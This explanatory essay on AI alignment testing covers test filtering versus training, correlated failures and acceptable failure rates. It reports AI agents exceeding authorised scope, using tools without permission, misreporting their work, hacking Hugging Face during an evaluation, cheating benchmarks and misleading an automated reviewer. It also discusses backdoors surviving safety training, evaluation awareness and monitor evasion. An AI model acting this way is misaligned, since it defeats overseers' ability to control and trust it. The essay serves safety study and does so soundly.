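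The developer in the example has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, most of them bad. A random idea from the list produces an aligned model 10% of the time. Her test is fairly good: 90% of aligned models pass it and 90% of misaligned models fail. (A later section discusses how anyone could measure such rates.) If she tried 1,000 ideas, she could expect these results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
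|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned models | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Only half of the 180 models that pass are aligned, because misaligned models are nine times as common before the test. A developer who tries one idea after another until a model passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Since 18% of runs pass, she should expect to need 5 or 6 runs.

The number of attempts doesn't change that 50%, as long as the ideas succeed or fail independently. The same is true of taking the first world that passes inspection in the siren-world example. But she has to fix the pass mark in advance and take the first model that reaches it, because keeping the highest scorer of a thousand would bring back the risks of a large search.

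More tests help if their mistakes are independent. Of the 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models that passed the first test, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned models also pass a second test of the same quality. A model that passes both therefore has a 90% chance of being aligned. It would take about 11 runs on average to get a model that passes both.

The author also gave a more pessimistic case, in which only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A pass then raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. Passing seven independent tests of that quality would raise it to 56%. But if each test passed 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, a developer would have to train about 118 models before one passed all seven, and no developer could afford that many frontier training runs.

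### Training until the model passes

The example also assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has a close neighbour, with almost the same weights, that is equally misaligned but passes. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to her training objective, the easiest way to remove the penalty is probably to move the model to that neighbour. All 1,000 models then pass, but only the same 100 are aligned, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned.

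The 50% figure is calculated from the assumptions, but the 10% figure is, as the author acknowledged, a guess about how training would respond to the penalty.

The author compared this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and testing for that by asking people to translate one sentence. If the giver stops people in the street without warning, the first one who can translate the sentence very probably speaks French. If she announces the sentence on a poster around the corner, people who speak no French will look up the translation on the way.

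Training against a detector can produce models that pass it and still misbehave, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the developer corrects each failing model in rounds until it passes. In each round, a misaligned model may stay unchanged, become aligned (a repair), or stay misaligned but start to pass (a superficial fix). The outcome depends only on the ratio of repairs to superficial fixes, not on the number of rounds. The table assumes that aligned models stay aligned.

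| Repairs for each superficial fix | Misaligned models repaired, out of 810 | Aligned share of all 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 74 | 17% |
| 1 | 405 | 51% |
| 10 | 736 | 84% |
| Repairs only | 810 | 91% |

Training on the test therefore does as well as the filter once repairs are about as common as superficial fixes, and it needs one training run (with some extra rounds) instead of 5 or 6. But the developer can't tell which row applies to her, because in every row 82% of her models fail at first and all of them pass in the end.

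Even in the last row, 9% of the models remain misaligned. These are the 90 that passed at the start, and training does not correct them because the test finds nothing wrong with them. This is the simplest form of the argument that repeated correction leaves undetected misalignment in place. Each round removes only misalignment that the test detects, so a growing share of what remains is the kind it misses. A long run of successful corrections is therefore evidence that little misalignment is left only if the developer also has a reason to think that the test misses little.

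Some experimental evidence supports the argument. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, including training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could fail to remove the backdoor even when combined. The researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so the result shows that hidden misbehaviour can survive safety training, but not how often it arises in ordinary training.

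### When training on the test is the better choice

A reply to the example accepted its arithmetic but rejected the rule that its author drew from it, that developers should filter with alignment tests and never train on them. The reply starts from Bayes' rule, written in odds. (A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.)

Odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

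The first factor is the base rate, and the fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the example they are 1/9 and 9, and their product is 1, or 50%. Both factors depend on how the developer trains her models. Putting the test into training usually lowers the likelihood ratio, because more misaligned models learn to pass. If it raises the base rate by a larger factor, however, the models that pass are more likely to be aligned than under the filter. Some invented figures illustrate the possibilities:

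| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| In training, superficial effect | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| In training, moderate real effect | 40% | 100% | 50% | 57% | 1.4 |
| In training, large real effect | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |
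| In training, honest models penalised | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% | 1.1 |

In the fourth row every model passes, so the test can no longer tell aligned models from misaligned ones, yet the developer does better than with the filter. Only in the last row would it be better to ignore the test result. The reply suggests this could happen if the test penalises a model for confessing mistakes, since a mostly aligned model that honestly reports small errors may then do worse than a misaligned one that admits nothing.

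Timing is the main reason to expect a real effect. Early in training, a model may be too weak to pass a test without having the property being tested, and its values may still be easy to change. Later, its values may be fixed, and it may be able to pass without changing them. If so, training on a test early could steer a model well even if the same test would be worthless on the finished model. In the reply's example, a developer asks a weak model whether it is aligned, keeps only versions that say yes, and then raises their intelligence with a curriculum that is easier for honest models than for dishonest ones. Whether values do become fixed in this way is an empirical question that the reply doesn't claim to answer.

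The reply also disputes how much the closeness of passing and failing models proves, because the effect of penalising failure depends on how the rest of the training objective scores them. If it already scores misaligned models that fail 10 units higher than those that pass, a penalty of 1 unit for failing will change little. The penalty pushes models towards superficial fixes mainly when the rest of the objective scores the two nearly equally. The rest of the objective is also never neutral about alignment. Ordinary training data and rewards already contain many rough stand-ins for good behaviour, so keeping the alignment test out of training doesn't make training free of them.

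Using a filter also requires a developer who can afford to discard models. In the reply's scenario, a run might cost $10 billion, and a company would discard a few models at most before giving up on the approach. If the developer uses the filter in the example and has money for three runs, there is a 55% chance that no model passes. If she releases the last model when none passes, her overall chance of releasing an aligned model is 23%, less than half the chance that a model that passes the filter is aligned.

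The reply is a good argument against a general rule. It is a weaker argument for training on any particular test, because the developer needs to know that the base rate has gone up, and she can't learn that from the test she trained on. She could tell the second and fourth rows of the table apart only with another test that wasn't used in training.

### When ideas fail together, and tests too

In the example so far, each idea on the developer's list succeeds or fails independently of the others. One reader thought this unrealistic because there is a decent chance that alignment is easy and many ideas work, and a decent chance that it is hard and practically none do. Independence is also doubtful because the ideas come from people who talk to one another, and two training runs may differ only in a few settings.

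Like the shared failures discussed earlier, this changes what a search can achieve. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 20% of her ideas work and that none do. An average idea still has a 10% chance of working, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failed test is now evidence that none of her ideas work.

| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned, independent ideas | The same chance, ideas that fail together |
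|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% |

If she keeps going until something passes, her overall chance of an aligned model is 35%. If none of the ideas on her list work, she always ends up with a misaligned model, because one eventually passes. In the most extreme case, she thinks there is a 10% chance that all her ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. Filtering without limit then gives her a 10% chance of an aligned model, the same as training against a test that is easy to circumvent. The test would still be very useful if she let its results change her mind, since a single failure lowers the chance that her ideas work from 10% to about 1%.

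The reply therefore recommends that a developer with a good test and spare runs use them to find out which of her training ideas are bad and drop those, rather than draw from the same list again. A record of the failures is part of the assurance for the model that finally passes, because someone who knew only that it had passed, and not that twenty others had failed before it, would greatly overestimate the chance that it was aligned.

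Tests can fail together as well. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, and harm requires all ten to fail at once, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion if the techniques fail independently and 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai also checked seven approaches to alignment against seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several approaches. The same arithmetic applies to alignment tests, but their analysis leaves out safety evaluations, so it doesn't show how strongly the tests' failures are correlated.

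Even a partial correlation between tests can make further testing counterproductive. Suppose that 45 of the 900 misaligned models in the example would pass any test of the usual kind, while the other misaligned models that pass the first test each have an independent 10% chance of passing each further test. Aligned models still pass each test 90% of the time.

| Number of tests a model must pass | Chance of alignment, independent tests | The same chance, 45 models pass everything |
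|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 62% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 57% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 44% |

After the second test, more tests of this kind will catch almost none of the remaining misaligned models, but each will still reject a tenth of the aligned models. By the tenth test, the developer is worse off than after the first. A different kind of test that catches some of the 45 would help her more than any number of further tests like these.

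### A model that OpenAI held back

Real development falls between using the test as a filter and using it as a training target. After a failed test, developers read what went wrong and choose the next change accordingly rather than at random, so some information about the test gets into the model through their decisions. A bare pass or fail carries at most one bit, a transcript of the failure carries much more, and training on the test uses its result at every step.

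Machine-learning researchers routinely use a validation set, which is a set of examples kept out of training, as a filter for choosing models, and they overfit to it far less than to the training data. That is encouraging, but an alignment test can also be systematically wrong about models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and adding similar test questions would not correct this.

A recent case has elements of both uses. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's results in internal alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorised scope and in how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1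 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model would use external tools and services without asking for permission.

Until then, OpenAI was using its tests as a filter. According to Engadget, it planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This plan is closer to using the tests as a training target, though how close depends on whether the new training resembles the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. If it does, a later pass on those tests is weaker evidence of alignment than the same pass by a model that had never received such training.

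The tests also measured conflicting goals. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but had become worse at staying in scope. Jain said that balancing the two was difficult. An agent that has learned to get past obstacles may also get past those its user set deliberately. A developer who trains on one of these tests and filters on the other may therefore see more models fail the filter, even if nothing else about her method has changed.

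In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model its most aligned and reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its scope. OpenAI had built the test after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Within weeks, OpenAI was holding back the next version partly over the same kind of behaviour, though that behaviour may have appeared on different tests. A perfect score is evidence about the model tested, and a modest amount of further training can make that evidence out of date.

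Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, which is the ability to recognise when it is being tested. Thezvi thinks tests become more misleading as evaluation awareness increases, so a similar score indicates that OpenAI is losing ground. If misaligned models use evaluation awareness to behave well during tests, it lowers the likelihood ratio in the formula, and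 an unchanged score is then weaker evidence of alignment than before.

The case shows that a commercial developer will sometimes reject a finished model because of alignment tests, and that such tests can detect a model that is worse than its predecessor. It reveals little about how many misaligned models would pass. The likelihood ratio also depends on that number, and nobody inside or outside the company knows it.

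### Automated alignment researchers

People no longer have to carry out each step of such a search themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, AI agents invented ways of training known failures out of small open models. The ten failures included deception, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks (requests disguised to get around a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received its scores. It then shared the result so that the other four could build on it. The candidates in this search are training methods, and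 each new proposal can draw on all the earlier scores.

Chen and colleagues kept three sets of tests apart. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks. They knew which benchmarks these were but saw none of the test questions, and an automated monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data. A method's score on a benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The second set was a held-out benchmark for each failure, which the researchers never mentioned to the agents. The third was a set of audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation.

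The researchers first used the held-out benchmark to check whether the agents' top-ranked method for each failure did better than the untrained model. They then used it to choose which of the leading methods to audit. The final test was the Petri audit, which played no part in any choice.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. The methods chosen for the Petri audits also did better than the untrained model in those audits for almost every failure and conversation length, and the held-out gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that a search can improve real behaviour by optimising for alignment tests. However, some held-out benchmarks were more similar than others to the tests used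 in the search. The one for power seeking consisted of unseen games from a benchmark the agents had optimised for, while the one for deception was a separate dataset.

The gains seem to have carried over because the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once. In another experiment, a team of agents optimized for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not worked on, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%, meaning the method made the model worse on one and hardly changed it on the other.

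Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams of eight agents, each team optimizing for a different jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's own benchmark, but on average the winning methods changed almost nothing on the other benchmarks. The agents saw only their scores, never the test questions, and that was enough for the search to find superficial fixes.

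The study also used a filter for side effects, which disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following precise instructions. All ten reported methods passed, but instruction-following scores fell with every one, and with five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the filter could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. By the same coin-toss reasoning as before, ten drops out of ten are very unlikely to be luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. A strong search can favour candidates that cause side effects too small for the filter to catch, even though each candidate passes.

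After each run, an AI monitor read the record of every attempt and flagged suspicious ones. The researchers excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) after a second review confirmed cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the automated reviewer, with some attempts in more than one group. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that cared more about its score could be a more serious problem.

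Honest searching can also raise the top score by luck, because picking the highest of many scores favours methods that were overrated by chance. This is called the optimiser's curse. The study compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not refine it after seeing results. They add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and therefore "biased upwards". The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each. If 150 methods all had a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors, the best score on a benchmark of that size would be about 9 points too high by luck. Combining several benchmarks only reduces this bias, while the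 held-out comparison avoids it altogether.

A smaller experiment used the audit, Petri, as the target. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and judged its attempts by their Petri scores. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Petri scores are weaker evidence here than in the audits of the small models because they guided the search, but this experiment is closer to what a developer would want to do in practice.

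All of these tests covered only failures that researchers had already named. Petri generated new scenarios, but it tested for the same ten kinds of misbehaviour as the benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner presented the same study on Anthropic's blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the words "well-characterized" in the paper's title describe the result more accurately. The paper acknowledges that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A harmful tendency outside the ten categories could therefore go undetected and uncorrected throughout the process, just as the 90 misaligned models in the example passed their test at the start.

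## When a small failure rate is not good enough

When a developer has done all the testing she can afford, some risk of failure remains, and she has to decide whether it is acceptable. Four conditions can make even a small failure rate unacceptable. (In this section, a candidate is an input or a possible action, unless the text says that it is a model.)

| Condition | A case where it holds | A case where it does not |
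|---|---|---|
| Something searches for failures | An attacker tries thousands of phrasings of a forbidden request | Customers ask a chatbot about their bills |
| Nobody can undo a failure | An agent deletes the only copy of a database | An agent proposes a change to a program, which a reviewer can reject |
| The system runs very many times | An assistant answers a billion people every week | A research group runs a model fifty times |
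| Errors are directed towards one end | An agent hides the same back door in every program it writes | An agent makes scattered typing errors |

A system can move from one column to the other without changing. The billing chatbot faces no search until a fraudster starts trying different phrasings to get other people's refunds.

### Repetition and selection

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one user in a million encountered a failure each week, about 1,200 users would be affected weekly. This involves no search, and each user's weekly risk is still one in a million.

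Repetition and selection are easy to confuse because the same formula applies to both. If one plan in a million is bad, a system that examines a million random plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad one. If bad plans rank first and the system carries out only the top-ranked plan, its single action has a 63% chance of being harmful. A system that carries out a million random plans without comparing them also has a 63% chance of at least one failure, but it averages only one failure per million actions.

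With repetition, the developer can calculate the total harm by multiplying the number of failures by the harm of each. If each of the 1,200 failures is a wrong refund of $50, the total is $60,000 a week, which a large company could easily pay. If each is a death, the total is more than 60,000 deaths a year, which no one would accept. If a single failure could cause a global catastrophe, keeping the risk below 1% over ten years would require a failure rate below about 1 in 60 trillion per user per week.

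An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures come separately or together. Among 1.2 billion users, one failure per million users a week could mean 1,200 unrelated failures every week, or a single fault that strikes 12 million users at once about every 200 years. The developer would learn about the unrelated failures within days but would probably have no warning of the shared fault.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives three reasons why nearly perfect alignment may not be enough. People use a system millions of times, a system that can copy itself may spread one failure to many others, and competition may favour systems that perform or survive better at the expense of alignment. Only the first reason involves repetition alone. Competition is a form of selection, so it can raise the failure rate itself.

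Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but denies that making failures rare enough solves the problem in practice. He is right about failures that spread, but a low enough rate does solve the problem when failures stay separate and do little damage.

Repetition can also lead to selection. If one of the 1,200 users publishes the prompt that caused the failure and a million people copy it, the old rate of one in a million is a poor predictor of the following week's failure rate.

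### Failures that people can correct

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote the work on heavy-tailed errors described earlier, thinks current alignment methods will be enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls.

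He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only a little better than the models before them. Each aligned model can also help people align the next one.

This argument holds only if people notice and survive the failures. Suppose a system has ten hidden flaws, and developers discover each one when it first causes a failure. If each failure independently has a 99% chance of being recoverable, there is a 90% chance that all ten are. If each has a 90% chance instead, the chance that all ten are recoverable falls to 35%.

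An Anthropic researcher replied that some failures might go unnoticed. He agreed that a single new model is unlikely to take over the world directly, but said that a misaligned model that helped design its successor could align the successor to itself. It might spoil the research simply by reversing the sign of some experimental results. Another commenter answered that careful cross-checks and traps would force such a model to do much more reasoning to avoid being caught, which would make it easier to detect.

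The researcher also thought that the gap in ability between successive models was growing, which would make each one harder for its predecessor to supervise. A critic replied that whether the gap is growing depends on the units. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but scores based on how often one model beats another have risen linearly. Neither directly measures how well one model can supervise the next.

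Rohin Shah, who leads artificial general intelligence safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, shares some of Garriga-Alonso's optimism. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he said researchers can already work on the underlying problems, such as how to oversee superhuman systems. But he saw some risk that methods that had worked before would fail once AI systems became powerful enough to take over. He also said that a model's tendency to misbehave can change considerably between versions because small changes late in training can have large effects, which is consistent with OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1.

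Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, also favours improving safeguards step by step. But he told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models are not really superhuman yet.

The same article reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, and that the lower estimate applies even if alignment research makes no further progress. A 5% risk might be acceptable for a failure that people could correct, but they could not correct or learn from extinction.

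### Reasons to assume the worst

If something searches for failures, a developer may have to plan for the worst case rather than the average one. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people give several reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them.

One reason a small failure rate may not be good enough is that an opponent may be choosing the outcome. If an unaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for traps, the AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, even if only a small share of possible actions are harmful. Shlegeris refers to Garrabrant's argument and agrees that people in this situation need systems that they can strongly argue are infallible.

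Another reason applies when most of the models that training could find are misaligned. Training might then produce a misaligned model even though nothing in the process is aimed at causing harm. If half of those models were aligned, Shlegeris would put humanity's chance of survival at 50%. If a few rare models could pass through training and then do harm, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". He admits he had confused these two reasons himself until a few days earlier.

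The distinction is useful, but a search can favour bad models even without an opponent. The risk then depends on how common bad models are among the models with high scores.

Shlegeris's other reasons are mostly about what to work on. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, because a method secure under that assumption also works in easier conditions. People may also work on the cases where they can make the most difference. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as research progresses, the same small amount of progress raises a 50% chance about 25 times as much as a 1% or 99% chance. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may therefore focus on cases that are worse than she expects.

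He also recommends guarding against dangers that are individually unlikely but numerous, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. He thinks there are probably a hundred others about as plausible as that one.

### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that AI developers need a security mindset. A programmer with this mindset looks for a reason to believe that her system has no exploitable weakness. It isn't enough to guard against each failure she can think of, because an attacker will look for weaknesses she missed. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues gave the example of an attacker who breaks into a program by combining a dozen flaws, none of them serious in normal use.

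Ben Pace used this idea to argue that understanding AI systems better can make them more useful without making them more secure. In his analogy, prisoners do maintenance work for the staff, who start watching one office block and rewarding good work there. The work improves, but prisoners who had planned to dig a tunnel from that block now dig it from the next one. Similarly, a tool that detects some kinds of bad reasoning in an AI system may leave a hostile system free to use other kinds.

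Shah replied that this level of security is necessary only if there is a powerful adversary, and that developers should avoid building one. He said they should make AI systems that try to do what people want and, if they can't, limit the systems' power or not build them. He conceded that this plan requires a very low failure rate, because a single random failure could create an adversary that would be hard to correct. His argument also assumed that AI abilities would grow gradually.

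Yudkowsky agrees that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. He proposes asking whether an AI would do harm if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. If it would, he considers the design faulty, like that of a space probe that would crash if all the other planets lined up, however unlikely that is. Yudkowsky and Shah both think developers should avoid creating an adversary, but Yudkowsky thinks this is much harder than Shah does.

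In a 2018 reply to Garrabrant's argument, one critic doubted that security requires a deep understanding of the other side. People often work against one another, yet they seem fairly good at keeping one another in check without knowing how human minds work. The critic suggested that people could perhaps maintain this balance step by step as AI systems become more powerful, but accepted that Garrabrant's argument holds for a superintelligence vastly smarter than people. Someone answered that security requires the same approach against people as against a superintelligence, but failures against people usually do much less harm.

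The comparison with people also assumes that some will object when others do wrong, but AI agents may not. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope, but wrote "peers doing it. We should continue". This is only one incident, involving agents from a single developer, but here the other agents' behaviour encouraged the misconduct instead of restraining it.

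### Random errors and directed errors

Suppose an agent must take five wrong steps to steal a company's data. If each step happens by accident in 1% of runs, independently of the others, all five happen together in 1 run in 10 billion. If the agent instead decides to steal the data in 1% of runs and is able to do it, all five happen in 1% of runs. A tester who counted each kind of wrong step separately would find a rate of 1% for each in both cases.

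In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether errors become more consistent as models improve and tasks get harder. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. With squared errors, the total error is bias² + variance. Error-incoherence is their term for the share that comes from variance.

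For example, suppose two models each answer 90% of a hundred yes-or-no questions correctly. One always gets the same ten questions wrong, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 90% chance of getting each question right on every attempt, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model has a survival instinct. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

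In all these settings, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more steps. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent the errors were. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or fell as size increased, though that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

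Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini reduced the variance, as theory predicts. But an agent often can't average its actions, because it can't undo what it has already done.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary on Anthropic's blog, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

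The forum writer RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the results on model size were "mixed at best" and that the measure was misleading. Under this measure, an excellent model counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are inconsistent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The research team replied that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The team suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

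*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern found with longer reasoning might come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

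The study provides little evidence about whether rare failures are directed toward a purpose. If a model deliberately sabotaged its work in 1% of attempts, always for the same purpose, and otherwise worked perfectly, its error-incoherence would be 99%. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that badly specified training goals did not meaningfully contribute to the errors. They worry that where goals are badly specified, the resulting bias will dominate the errors of more capable models.

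Making an error only some of the time also gives a model little protection against a search. If a model gives a forbidden answer at random in 1% of attempts, someone who asks 300 times has a 95% chance of getting it at least once. Averaging several answers would help an honest user, but an attacker needs only one bad answer.

### The comparison with aviation

Aviation engineers accept a small risk of disaster. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites US Federal Aviation Administration guidance that sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 flight hours.

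Nobody can measure such a rate before an aircraft enters service. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 300 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers instead argue for the figure based on the reliability of the parts and how the design combines them. For example, if three systems fail independently, each in one hour out of a thousand, all three fail in the same hour about once in 10^9 hours.

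Navaie treats the figure only as an analogy, because alignment has no comparable record of past failures, no well-defined set of ways to fail and no stable conditions. Navaie proposes that safety claims should need stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

The unit of measurement also matters, because one failure per billion users a week would still mean about one failure a week at OpenAI's scale. The AI professor Stuart Russell, quoted by Transformer, said that companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the levels people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on that scale, so the comparison must rely on a subjective probability rather than a count of failures.

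The engineers' calculation also assumes that nothing is searching for the hour in which the aircraft is weakest. A saboteur could wait until two of the three systems have failed, or disable all three at once, and multiplying their separate failure rates would then be meaningless. Navaie notes that other safety-critical fields largely don't face this problem, whereas an advanced AI model may hide unsafe behaviour during tests.

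The target can still be useful when the search is limited. If a system chooses among 1,000 actions drawn from the conditions for which engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10^9, the limit on selection from an earlier section keeps the risk below one in a million. That limit gives no protection against an attacker who can write any input he likes. Without a proof, a developer facing such an attacker needs evidence about the worst inputs the attacker could construct, which may never occur in ordinary use.

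## Testing an assurance by searching for counterexamples

A developer who fears that a strong search could find a counterexample to her assurance can run such a search first. She might ask testers for the worst inputs they can find, or ask auditors to look for a goal that the finished model does not reveal. If they find a counterexample, the assurance is false, but if they find nothing, either the assurance is true or the search was too weak. In this section, a candidate is an input when testers attack a single model, a trained model when researchers measure how good an audit is, and a training process in the last part.

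### Alignment stress tests

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind approaches such a search, which they call an alignment stress test. It usually has four steps:

1. Start with the argument that some method makes a model safe.
2. Identify a key property that the argument relies on.
3. Test whether the property holds, including in the worst cases the testers can construct.
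4. If a test produces a counterexample, conclude that the method has a weakness.

The testers may choose anything that the argument leaves open. For example, a developer might claim that a model will be honest if it is trained on people's ratings of its answers. The claim doesn't limit where the model is used, so it covers every situation, and the testers need to find only one in which the model lies. The developer could narrow the claim to customers' ordinary questions about their bills. The testers would then have fewer choices, but the assurance would cover less, and the developer would have to prevent every other use.

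One case study concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected an image classifier's answer. People had assumed that the maps showed what the classifier had learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in some of a classifier's layers with random numbers, which destroyed whatever those layers had learned. Some kinds of map looked much the same afterwards, so they could not have been showing what those layers had learned.

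A second case shows how much such tests depend on the testers' skill. Several papers at a 2018 machine-learning conference presented defences that used a similar technique against adversarial examples. Within a few months, Anish Athalye and colleagues had designed better attacks, which completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh. The defences had passed their inventors' tests only because those tests were too weak.

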